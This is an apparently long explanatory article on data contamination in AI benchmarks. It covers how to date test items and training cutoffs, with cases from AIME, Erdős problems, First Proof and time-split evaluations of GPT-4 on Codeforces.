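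| Stated publication date | Usually the first version of the page | Later edits, sidebars, plain errors |
| Search-engine indexing date | When the engine recorded the page | Usually later than publication; does not cover later edits |

Archive captures are the best evidence that a text had appeared by a given date, because a third party recorded both the content and the time. They are rarely the earliest evidence, so the usual approach is to start from a stated date and look for a capture that confirms it.

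A version history shows when each line changed, so commits can date a single sentence rather than a whole file. However, Git, the most common version-control system, takes the date from the programmer's own computer, and the programmer can change it. Even an accurate date may not show when the text became public. If somebody commits a test set to a private repository in 2023 and makes the repository public in 2025, the commit will still be dated 2023.

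### A standard of proof from patent offices

Patent examiners have detailed rules for dating web pages. An invention is not new if the public had access to it before the application's filing date, so an examiner who cites a web page against an application must establish that the page was public before that date. An auditor must likewise establish whether a test question or answer was public before the model's training cutoff.

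In the European Patent Office's *Establishing the publication date*, the examiner first checks whether the date is correct, and then whether the content in question was public on that date. The second check would catch the missile database and sidebar cases.

If a web page's date is missing or doubtful, patent examiners can use other evidence. The European Patent Office's *Disclosures which have no date or an unreliable date*, from a since-revised edition of its guidelines, lists web archives, version histories, automatic forum timestamps and indexing dates. It adds that gaps in an archive do not make its existing captures less credible. If none of this evidence establishes a date, examiners treat the page as published on the day they retrieved it.

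*“Printed Publications” as Prior Art* (2024), the equivalent guidance from the United States Patent and Trademark Office, accepts the capture time shown in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine unless the applicant successfully challenges it. It advises more care with timestamps on social media. The World Intellectual Property Organization coordinates international patent applications. Its *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* distinguish trusted publishers, such as newspapers and journals, from sites of unknown reliability. They also treat a page dated only "March 2024" as published on 31 March. Auditors can adopt this rule when setting the latest date by which a text had first appeared, since the last day of the month is the safe choice.

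The European Patent Office (2009) told its examiners to judge dates on the balance of probabilities, which meant they had to be convinced of a date but did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. In April, the European Patent Office (2026) removed from its guidelines the distinction between this standard and a stricter one, "up to the hilt". The deciding body must now be convinced, given the evidence and the circumstances, that the alleged fact occurred.

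Auditors should be more cautious than patent examiners about assuming that a web page has not changed. WIPO's guidelines tell examiners to assume this unless there is evidence otherwise. That is workable in a patent case because the applicant has a strong reason to look for such evidence, but a contamination audit may have nobody with a similar reason to look. A third of the pages in El Lahib and colleagues' searches contained information from after the cutoff.

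A document can also be online without counting as "public" in patent law. An American court held that a technical report on a university website was not a publication because an interested reader could not reasonably have found it, since the site listed reports only by author or year and its search function was unreliable. A crawler that follows every link could still have collected the report.

### The record for one item

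The AIME problem shows what an entry might look like. Students sat the test on 31 January and 1 February 2024, according to Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I*. Areteem, a mathematics education company, then published the answers in a blog post, *2024 AIME I Answer Key Released* (2024). The post's machine-readable record gives its publication time as 21:53 GMT on 2 February and its last change as 21:58.

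| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Not before | 31 January 2024, if the organisers kept the problem secret until the test |
| Question, not after | Day of retrieval, until the wiki's version history gives an earlier date |
| Answer, not after | 2 February 2024, 21:58 GMT |
| Places consulted | Art of Problem Solving wiki; Areteem's blog post and its machine-readable record |
| Still to search | Version history of the wiki page; archive captures of both sites; Common Crawl from February 2024; older problem collections |

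The answer's limit is 21:58 rather than 21:53 because somebody may have changed the key in those five minutes. A note in Areteem's post supports the date. According to the note, the official answer to Question 12 was 384 as of 2 February but should be 385, and an update will follow. The note is still there, as one would expect if nobody has edited the post since. But a site's owner can usually set a post's times by hand, so an archive capture would be stronger evidence.

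The question and the answer need separate entries because the post lists answers and topics but not the problems. The wiki page has the question, but the contest date at the top does not show when someone added the text.

The entry can then be compared with any training cutoff. The answer key was available before a June 2024 cutoff. For a model whose data ends in October 2023, the item is clean only if the organisers kept the problem secret and no equivalent problem had appeared earlier. Two practices in the European Patent Office's *Technical details and general remarks* are also worth copying. Examiners must note when they retrieved a page and how they obtained its date, and they should check the time zone if the dates are close.

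### Proving that a secret item exists

Benchmark creators can prove that their questions existed by a certain date without revealing them. They need a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover an unknown text from its hash except by guessing.

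The creators combine the item x with a long random string r and publish only the hash:

h = H(r, x)

When the creators later reveal the random string r and the item x, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Without the random string, an outsider could work out an AIME answer from its hash by hashing all 1,000 possible answers and seeing which one matched. Hashing each item separately lets the creators reveal one and keep the rest private.

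The hash itself needs a reliable date, so the creators should publish it where they cannot change it later, for example in a newspaper or on a page that a web archive captures the same day.

Let W be the date somebody wrote the item, D the date its hash was published, and F the date the item first appeared. The hash proves that W ≤ D, and W ≤ F because an item cannot appear before somebody writes it. But F could still fall before or after D. Anyone can hash a puzzle from a 1950 textbook today, and the hash will look no different from that of a puzzle written this morning. The hash also doesn't prove that the creators kept the item secret. It does prove that they have not changed the item since D, so they cannot have adapted it to a model released later.

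### What no search reaches

Deleted pages are the most obvious gap in the searchable record. For example, a crawler may have collected a forum thread in 2016, before the forum closed. If no archive holds a copy, a model could have learned from the thread even though no search will find it. USPTO's guidance mentions that some social media sites are also missing from the Wayback Machine.

The European Patent Office treats text behind a paywall as public, comparing it to a book that people have to buy. Ordinary crawlers usually collect only the opening lines, but developers can license the full text, so a question in a subscription-only journal may be in one model's training data but not another's.

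Text in private datasets is even harder to date. Developers buy questions and solutions from contractors, and these may never appear on the web. The relevant date is when a particular developer received the text, rather than when it first became public, and only that developer's records can show it.

Searches can miss public text that is stored in images or PDFs. A scanned exam paper has no searchable words until someone runs text-recognition software on it, which a model's developer may have done and the builders of a search index may not have. In PDFs, a hyphen at the end of a line or a garbled formula is enough to prevent an exact match. Infini-gram mini is also case-sensitive and, like any exact search, misses paraphrases. For an item that might come from an old exam, the auditor may have to read the likely sources, as the dictionary's first volunteers did.

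## What if a new test question is older than it looks?

Contest organisers can keep a new AIME problem secret until the test, but they can't control whether someone has already posed an equivalent one, as happened with the 2025 contest.

Question 1 of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, it is divisible by b + 7 only if 56 is too. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70.

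The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos expected small models to score close to zero on the new contest, but they got between a quarter and a half of it right. He therefore used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, to look for similar problems. Within days of the contest, he had found a problem on Quora, a question-and-answer site, that was identical to one in the contest. Rute (2025), in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, reported the match on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean and asked whether completely new contest problems are possible.

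One participant there understood that Papailiopoulos had picked three questions at random and found older versions of all three. If only a third of the test's questions had predecessors, three random picks would all have them less than one time in 25. The problems were therefore available, but this doesn't show that the small models had trained on them.

### How the Olympiad screens its problems

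Joseph Myers, who helped select the problems for the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, replied in Rute's thread that some similarity to known problems is inevitable, especially in easier contests such as AIME. The Olympiad's selection committee tries to remove problems that are already known, are too close to known ones, or would be trivial given a known result, and the jury can then remove more. In 2019 the committee dropped several problems because they had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s.

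Some known problems get through anyway. Myers named one problem each from 2004, 2007 and 2018 that later turned out to be known. Another participant pointed to the 1983 Olympiad, where contestants had to determine whether one can choose 1,983 whole numbers up to 100,000 with no three evenly spaced. As far as he could tell, papers published by 1936 already contained the answer.

Myers did not think this gave an AI system an unfair advantage, since a human contestant may also know an old problem. That is reasonable for a contest, but a benchmark score is supposed to show how a model handles questions that were not in its training data, and a model is trained on far more old journals than any teenage contestant has read. He also warned against checking whether an unreleased problem is new by typing it into somebody else's AI model, because doing so may leak the problem.

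### Open problems with old answers

Even a research problem listed as open may have a published solution that could leak. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions and conjectures, and Thomas Bloom's website catalogues them and marks each as open or solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Using GPT-5 to search the literature, the researchers found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

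In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems marked open in December 2025. Human graders could give a clear verdict on 200 of its candidate solutions. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those relied on a flawed or misread statement of the problem. Of the 13 remaining problems, eight already had solutions in the literature. The agent cited the older work in five cases. In the other three, it worked out a solution and people found the older one afterwards.

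The search for earlier solutions took longer than any other part of the project. The team's specialists looked first, and then outside experts read the solutions privately. These checks reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five. The team treats five as an upper bound, and thinks people probably found these results years ago but didn't consider them worth publishing.

The three rediscovered solutions differ in how close the older text was. Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients C(2n, n), which run 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two equal products out of distinct ones. Aletheia found a formula that gives a new pair of products for every k from 3 upwards. For k = 3 it gives

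C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

Neel Somani then obtained a solution with ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* records Somani's formula using a variable a, and replacing a with k − 1 turns it into Aletheia's. Later, somebody noticed that China had set nearly the same problem in 2012, in a test to select its Olympiad team. The forum users yunxiu and littletush give the problem in English in *2012 China Team Selection Test*. The task was to find infinitely many pairs of sets whose products have the ratio 2012, whereas Erdős needed the ratio 1. Dividing one solution of the Chinese problem by another gives the ratio 1, but one must still make sure that no number occurs twice on the same side.

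A 2014 blog post already contained essentially the same result for Problem 659, which is about sets of points with few distinct distances, but it did not rule out one of the four-point arrangements that a full solution must exclude. The answer to Problem 1089 appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

Feng and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied these sources. The agent had never opened the blog post or the 1981 paper, but in the second case it had repeatedly mentioned the paper's 1983 sequel. Feng and colleagues consider that case likely to be "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without attribution. The logs only show what the agent looked up while working, so they cannot rule out subconscious plagiarism in the other two cases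 either.

An answer can even be older than its question. Problem 333, which Erdős posed in 1980, follows from a theorem he published with Donald Newman in 1977. In 1947, Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to the conjecture in Problem 707, decades before Erdős made it. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), which deals with the mathematics behind Problem 707, invites readers to look for other Erdős problems solved before they were posed. An auditor who searches only from the date of the question onward would miss such answers.

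*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a community wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems, with data up to 30 June 2026. AI systems reached 57 results largely alone for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For another 24, someone later found comparable earlier work, so about three in ten of the results that first looked new had a predecessor. This resembles the dictionary's antedating rate, but it covers only problems that AI managed to solve, and those may be the ones most likely to have forgotten solutions. Someone may also still find earlier work for some of the 57.

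KoishiChan, a forum participant who had found older solutions to several problems that AI had supposedly solved first, looked for one to Erdős Problem 728 and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that an older solution may still exist.

Benchmarks built from open problems also have this uncertainty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) excluded a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of group theory problems, because a second review found the answer in the literature. Epoch AI (2026) built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, of which 17 have since been solved. It points out that the latest training cutoff of any model it has tested is June 2026, before any of the solutions. The models therefore can't have been trained on the solutions Epoch lists, but they could have been trained on a forgotten one from, say, 1965.

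### Questions that mathematicians had just answered

Mathematicians can reduce this risk by setting questions that came up in their own recent work. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten such questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until the 13th. They say the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum.

They checked this partly with AI. Over several weeks they put about twenty candidate questions to models from Google and OpenAI, and excluded any for which a model found an earlier answer they had not known about. They accepted some risk of a leak, because by their reading Google kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30, even with the use of their chats for training switched off.

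Close relatives of three answers turned up all the same:

- **Question 1.** Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of the proof on his own homepage some time earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.
- **Question 9.** Joe Kileel had published a theorem on the third-order case with two colleagues in 2024, and the question was the fourth-order version. Kileel thought that a model which found and understood the paper would have a head start.
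- **Question 10.** A model's solution was faster than Tammy Kolda's own. Kolda searched the web for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in a paper from 2016.

Kolda chose that search phrase after reading the model's solution. Someone with only the question might not have known what to search for. This is a reason to search for older texts again after models have answered a test.

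Screening was stricter in the second round. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had contributors test their problems in April on models whose providers retained no data. The team discarded one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly.

Problem 2 passed this screening, although its author had previously published a solution to an analogous problem. Three of the four AI systems in the final test solved it, all by adapting the earlier proof. Several solutions followed the older paper's phrasing line by line and kept its labels without citing it. The systems could download papers during the test, so the borrowed phrasing doesn't show that the paper was in their training data.

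### Duplicates that nobody copied

In all these cases, somebody looked for the predecessors of one particular problem. Spiesberger and colleagues searched in bulk for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish.

They compared texts by their embeddings instead of searching for strings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the later training data for Olmo 3 Instruct. For each test item, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts and had a language model judge whether each was a real duplicate. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand and found the model's judgments generally sound.

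Every MBPP item had a duplicate among its 100 closest texts, as did 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. The share depends on how many of the closest texts one checks, and for CodeForces it fell to 28.4% when only the single closest text was counted. Easier problems were more likely to have duplicates. MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles in story form, apparently had none.

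To measure the effect on scores, they trained Olmo 3 on material related to one half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They tried several kinds of rewriting for MuSR and for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and the table shows one kind for each. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Semantic duplicates: trained half / other half |
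|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, the duplicates raised scores almost as much as exact copies did, but on ZebraLogic they made little difference. Texts that were similar to MuSR and MBPP items but not duplicates hardly raised scores.

They also tested a more realistic level of duplication by mixing 500 duplicates of MuSR items into a training set of 10,000 examples. This gave each item four duplicates, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Olmo 3 then outscored a model trained on clean data by 16.9 percentage points on the half with duplicates and by 11.4 points on the other half. Two Qwen models showed similar gains. MBPP consists of short routine exercises, so a harder benchmark would probably have fewer natural duplicates.

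The gains on the other half are a problem for dating items one at a time. A model may do better on a question that has no predecessor because the training data contained duplicates of other questions in the same benchmark. Olmo 3's scores on a different benchmark of the same kind stayed flat, so the model seems to have learned the style of MuSR questions rather than how to reason better in general.

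Many of these duplicates were probably written independently of the benchmark. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and thousands of programmers have written functions to do that without having seen the test. Neither secrecy nor a canary string can keep such duplicates out of training data.

### Matches hidden by translation

A translated test question poses the same problem as the original but shares no strings with it. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026) trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions and tested them on the English originals. All four improved as the share of translated questions rose from 0% to 100%. Mistral, the largest, went from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen gained least, from 55.3% to 58.1%.

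Some of this may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. At 100% exposure, every test question had been in the training set, so there were no unexposed questions for comparison. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure. Two common methods for detecting contamination from a model's behaviour, both applied in English, mostly missed the Arabic training.

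An auditor who searches only in English will therefore date some items too late. This is especially likely with contest problems, because dozens of countries set their own and students translate them for one another. Abbas and colleagues did not search for older texts, but their results suggest a search should cover at least the languages in which such problems commonly circulate.

### How similar must the older text be?

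Whether an item is "older than it looks" depends on what counts as the same item. The strictest standard is an exact match, meaning the same wording of the question and its solution. A looser one accepts any text that reaches the same answer by the same method. The loosest accepts any text containing the technique that the solution needs. A text that meets a strict standard also meets the looser ones, so loosening the standard can only move the first attestation earlier:

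A(technique) ≤ A(answer and method) ≤ A(exact)

The gaps can be large. The dates below are for solutions and come from the searches described above, so a better search could find an earlier date for any of them.

| Solution | Exact match | Same answer and method | Same technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 397 | 2026 | 2012, if the different ratio does not matter | 2012 or earlier |
| Erdős 659 | 2026 | 2026, because the blog post leaves a gap | 2014 |
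| *First Proof*, question 10 | 2026 | 2026 | 2016 |

An exact match is easy to check, and two auditors with the same archive will agree on it. It works well for checking whether a copy of the test was in circulation. But it misses a page with the question "For which b does b + 7 divide 9b + 7?", which is the same core problem as the AIME question but shares no phrase with it.

Requiring the same answer and method catches such pages, but the method requirement can be too strict. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős Problem 281 passed as new until KoishiChan pointed out that an older theorem settles the problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as calling the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones. That difference matters for deciding whether the model copied its proof, but much less for deciding whether the problem was safe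 to use as a test, because a model could have learned the older proof and passed with that. If a benchmark marks only the final answer, as AIME does, any text containing the answer gives it away, whatever the method.

Dating test items by when their techniques first appeared would place nearly all of them before any training cutoff. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Problem 728 as open but minor, and says that it was solved with known methods. Most contest problems can be solved with known methods too, and Myers observed that much of problem-solving is spotting and combining ideas one has seen before. A shared technique is also poor evidence of copying. Myers gave the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved a 2024 Olympiad problem. A human might have recognised an idea from a 2005 problem in the 2024 one, but AlphaProof had not trained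 on past Olympiad solutions.

Still, an auditor can't ignore technique altogether. In the second *First Proof* round, three systems needed little more than an older proof and a way to translate it. That case differs from ordinary learning in how little work remained once the systems had the older text. The Olympiad committee applies a similar test when it asks whether a known result would make a problem trivial, and Myers noted that the answer may depend on how hard the problem would be without the result.

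An auditor could test this by giving the older text to a model that fails the item and checking whether it then succeeds. This is only a proposal, and the result would depend on the model, since a stronger one can use a fainter hint. The auditor should also try unrelated texts of the same length to measure how often the model succeeds by luck on a second attempt.

Until somebody has tested such a procedure, it is safer to record the earliest known appearance under each standard of matching than to choose one standard. The entry for Problem 397 would list the 2012 test as an equivalent rather than exact match and explain that the ratio differs. A reader who thinks the difference matters can then use the later date.

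## When does a model's training data end?

Besides an item's date, the comparison requires C, the end of the model's training data. The earlier examples treated C as a single known day. Auditors usually take C from the developer's documentation, but that date is approximate because developers collect different parts of the data at different times.

For example, OpenAI's specifications page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a training data summary required by the European Union's AI Act, gives later dates. OpenAI's crawler collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and the latest collection date for any of the data is 6 August, before the model's release on 3 September. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts the end of the crawl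 in December 2025 and the latest collection in February 2026.

OpenAI does not say what data it collected for GPT-6 Astra between May and August. Some of it may be post-training data, since OpenAI also trained the model on users' conversations, tasks written by professionals and text generated by its earlier models. Paleka and colleagues warn that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and that user preference data collected afterward contains a little information about later events. The Nemotron developers found that post-training data can contain benchmark questions, so even a little late data can matter for test items.

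Coverage also thins out before the crawl ends. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so a crawl that stops in May 2026 has far fewer pages about April 2026 than a later crawl will.

### What developers publish

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, looked up the official dates for ten models. These are seven of them:

| Model | Released | Stated end of knowledge or training data |
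|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 for some domains |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge, July 2025 for training data |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October 2026 | No overall date; a crawl from about 2024 to 2026 |
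| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 August 2026 | None found |

A date given to the day can still be months too early. OpenAI gives such a date for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's latest data collection was more than three months later.

Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a reliable-knowledge date and a training-data date. They are the same month for Claude Fable 5 but five months apart for Haiku 4.5. The reliable-knowledge date is more useful to somebody asking about recent events. An auditor needs the training-data date, which is given in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, because training data from a month with patchy coverage can still include the page with the test question.

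The European summaries are a new source of such dates, but their wording is often vague. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticises phrases such as Anthropic's "some data was collected up to" a date. The summaries can also be older than the latest version of a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially.

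### Measuring the cutoff from the model

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring a model's cutoff instead of relying on the developer's date. It introduces the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that a model matches best. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and news.

Their measure of fit is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens,

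perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

The team took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values for each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff.

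Models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's perplexity was still lowest on text from around January 2020, because other websites reproduce Wikipedia articles.

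Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes for the mismatches:

- **Old text in new crawls.** Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
- **Failed deduplication.** Developers try to keep only one copy of each text, but their software missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. Old versions therefore piled up.

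The Pile had relatively little crawled text, and its creators deliberately included the Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

This makes the effective cutoff risky as a substitute for C. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, but its data contained Wikipedia text from 2023. An item copied from a 2022 article would seem too recent to be in the training data, even though it was there. An auditor needs the date of the latest version in the data, but perplexity shows only which versions dominate.

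The method also needs dated versions of a source and access to the model's probabilities, so Cheng and colleagues reported results only for open models.

### Asking about dated events

A simpler probe also works on closed models. The tester turns off web access, asks about events from successive months, and looks for the point where correct answers stop. In FutureSearch's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ends in July 2025, could not name the winner of New York's mayoral election that November.

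Events used to estimate a model's cutoff have to be hard to predict. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for economic statistics up to 2027, and it supplied them even though its knowledge ended in 2024. Its written reasoning showed that it had switched to forecasting. Guessing causes a similar problem. *HindsightBench* (2026) defines the effective cutoff as the last month in which a recall score exceeds 0.1, but reports it only for models that recall outcomes better than chance. Three small models failed that check, and their apparent cutoffs reflected continued guessing rather than recall.

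Li and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, a straight decline and a low level, and reported the first month at the low level. They would therefore report May for a model that knew everything up to 30 April and nothing afterwards.

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra was June, which fits a crawl running into May better than it fits the stated cutoff of 30 April. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was also June, four months after its stated cutoff, though resampling the questions gave estimates from March to June. Harder questions cannot explain much of the drop in Astra's accuracy. Accuracy fell by 50 percentage points between the first and last four months of Astra's test period, while four older Qwen models, all released before that period, fell by an average of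 4 points on the same questions.

The Claude models show how gradually knowledge can fade. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to decline in October 2025 and reached the low level in June 2026, the month of its stated cutoff. It reached that level in March for questions about market movements and in June for questions about industries. Haiku 4.5 reached the low level in February 2025, although its training data ran until July. Its accuracy was poor throughout, so the estimate is rough and ranges from July 2024 to April 2025. Even April is three months before the data ended, so this probe can miss the last months of training data.

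*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find sudden drops in their scores. Many models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on news up to February 2023, 0.93 on news from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later news. The last drop is close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an earlier training stage. But eleven models from nine developers had a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. It seems unlikely that all nine stopped collecting data then, so the questions or the web's coverage of the news may have changed instead.

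### Why the model's own answer is weak evidence

Asking the model for its cutoff is quicker, but the answers are often badly wrong. When Pęzik and colleagues asked, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before OpenAI's stated date of July 2024. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model. Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, a year too early.

A model has no record of its own training, so its answer about its cutoff can only come from its training text or its instructions. Text about cutoffs written before a model's release will mostly be about older models.

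A model's "I don't know" is also weak evidence of when its training data ends. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026. When they made it pick an option, it was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they allowed it to abstain, it did so on 96.4% of the same questions. A tester who counted the abstentions as ignorance would have dated its cutoff far too early.

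Paleka and colleagues give a less certain example. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, had no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

### An item from two months after the cutoff

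Suppose a test item asks for the margin in a referendum, and officials announced the count on 30 June 2026. Nobody could have known the margin sooner, and the first page with the answer appeared that day, so the earliest possible date, E, and the first attestation, A, are both 30 June. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff, C, is 30 April 2026. The item is clean because C < E.

But C is uncertain, so the auditor should replace it with a range, from the stated cutoff (C₁) to the latest date on which the developer may have added data (C₂). There are then three possible verdicts:

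- If E > C₂, the item is clean.
- If A < C₁, the text was available before the data ended.
- Otherwise, the model may have seen the item.

Using OpenAI's latest collection date, C₂ is 6 August. Because 30 June falls between 30 April and 6 August, the verdict changes from clean to possibly seen.

It is possible that Astra was trained on the page, but it may still be unlikely. OpenAI's own crawl had ended by then, and Li and colleagues found that Astra's knowledge of financial facts was already at its low level in June. The page would have had to come from another source, such as post-training data, which the stated cutoff can't rule out.

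Most developers do not publish a latest collection date. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as C₂. They note that the gap between cutoff and release is shrinking, so the buffer may end at the release date anyway. For GPT-6 Astra, this would move C₂ to 3 September, and a question about an event on 10 September would be clean.

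The release date is a safe limit only if the model does not change afterwards. Downloaded weights stay fixed, but a company can update a model that it runs on its own servers. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Li and colleagues therefore recorded the dates they tested it, 22 to 25 October 2026.

Facts from after the training cutoff can also reach a model through its system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

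### When the model can search the web

No cutoff protects a test if the model can search the web while taking it. As FutureSearch points out, a forecasting system that looks up a candidate after the election will find out who won. Limiting the search by date does not reliably prevent this. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b's forecasting error was less than half as large with the pages that leaked most as with leak-free pages.

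If a question has a fixed answer, a single web page may be enough to reveal it to a model. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the model had web access and, if so, which pages it opened before answering.

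## Do lower scores on newer questions show contamination?

Time-split evaluation needs only a model, its training cutoff and dated test items. It works on closed models too, because it doesn't require the training data or the model's probabilities.

A post-cutoff decline is a lower score on items published after the cutoff than on items published before it. Researchers have often taken one as evidence of contamination, reasoning that the model could have trained on the older items but not on the newer ones, so its extra success on the older ones comes from memory. That follows only if the two groups are otherwise alike. In general,

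observed decline = gain from contamination + difference in difficulty + chance.

For questions about facts, a fourth term is the recency effect, a model's legitimate advantage on matters close to its training cutoff. A decline in scores shows contamination only to the extent that the other terms are small.

### GPT-4 and the programming contests

Programmers noticed such a decline as soon as GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The problems were among the easiest on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests.

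In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) studied the pattern on a much larger scale. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a September 2021 cutoff, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also tested the models on 765 earlier and 72 later problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. The models wrote programs for the Codeforces problems but had to give the Project Euler answers directly.

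The team also measured how widely each problem had spread on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. They counted how often its title or number appeared in public repositories and took the logarithm of the count. Then they fitted a regression of the form

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff.

The pass rate is the share of a problem's test cases that the model gets right. The multiplication lets difficulty and GitHub presence have different effects before and after the cutoff. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where the odds of passing are p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of passing. A ratio above 1 means that the odds rise when the variable increases by one unit.

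| | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GitHub presence | 1.045 | 1.000 (not significant) | 1.025 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| Codeforces, difficulty | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.115 | 0.228 |
| Project Euler, GitHub presence | 1.478 | – | 1.277 (not significant) | – |
| Project Euler, difficulty | 0.145 | – | 0.165 | – |

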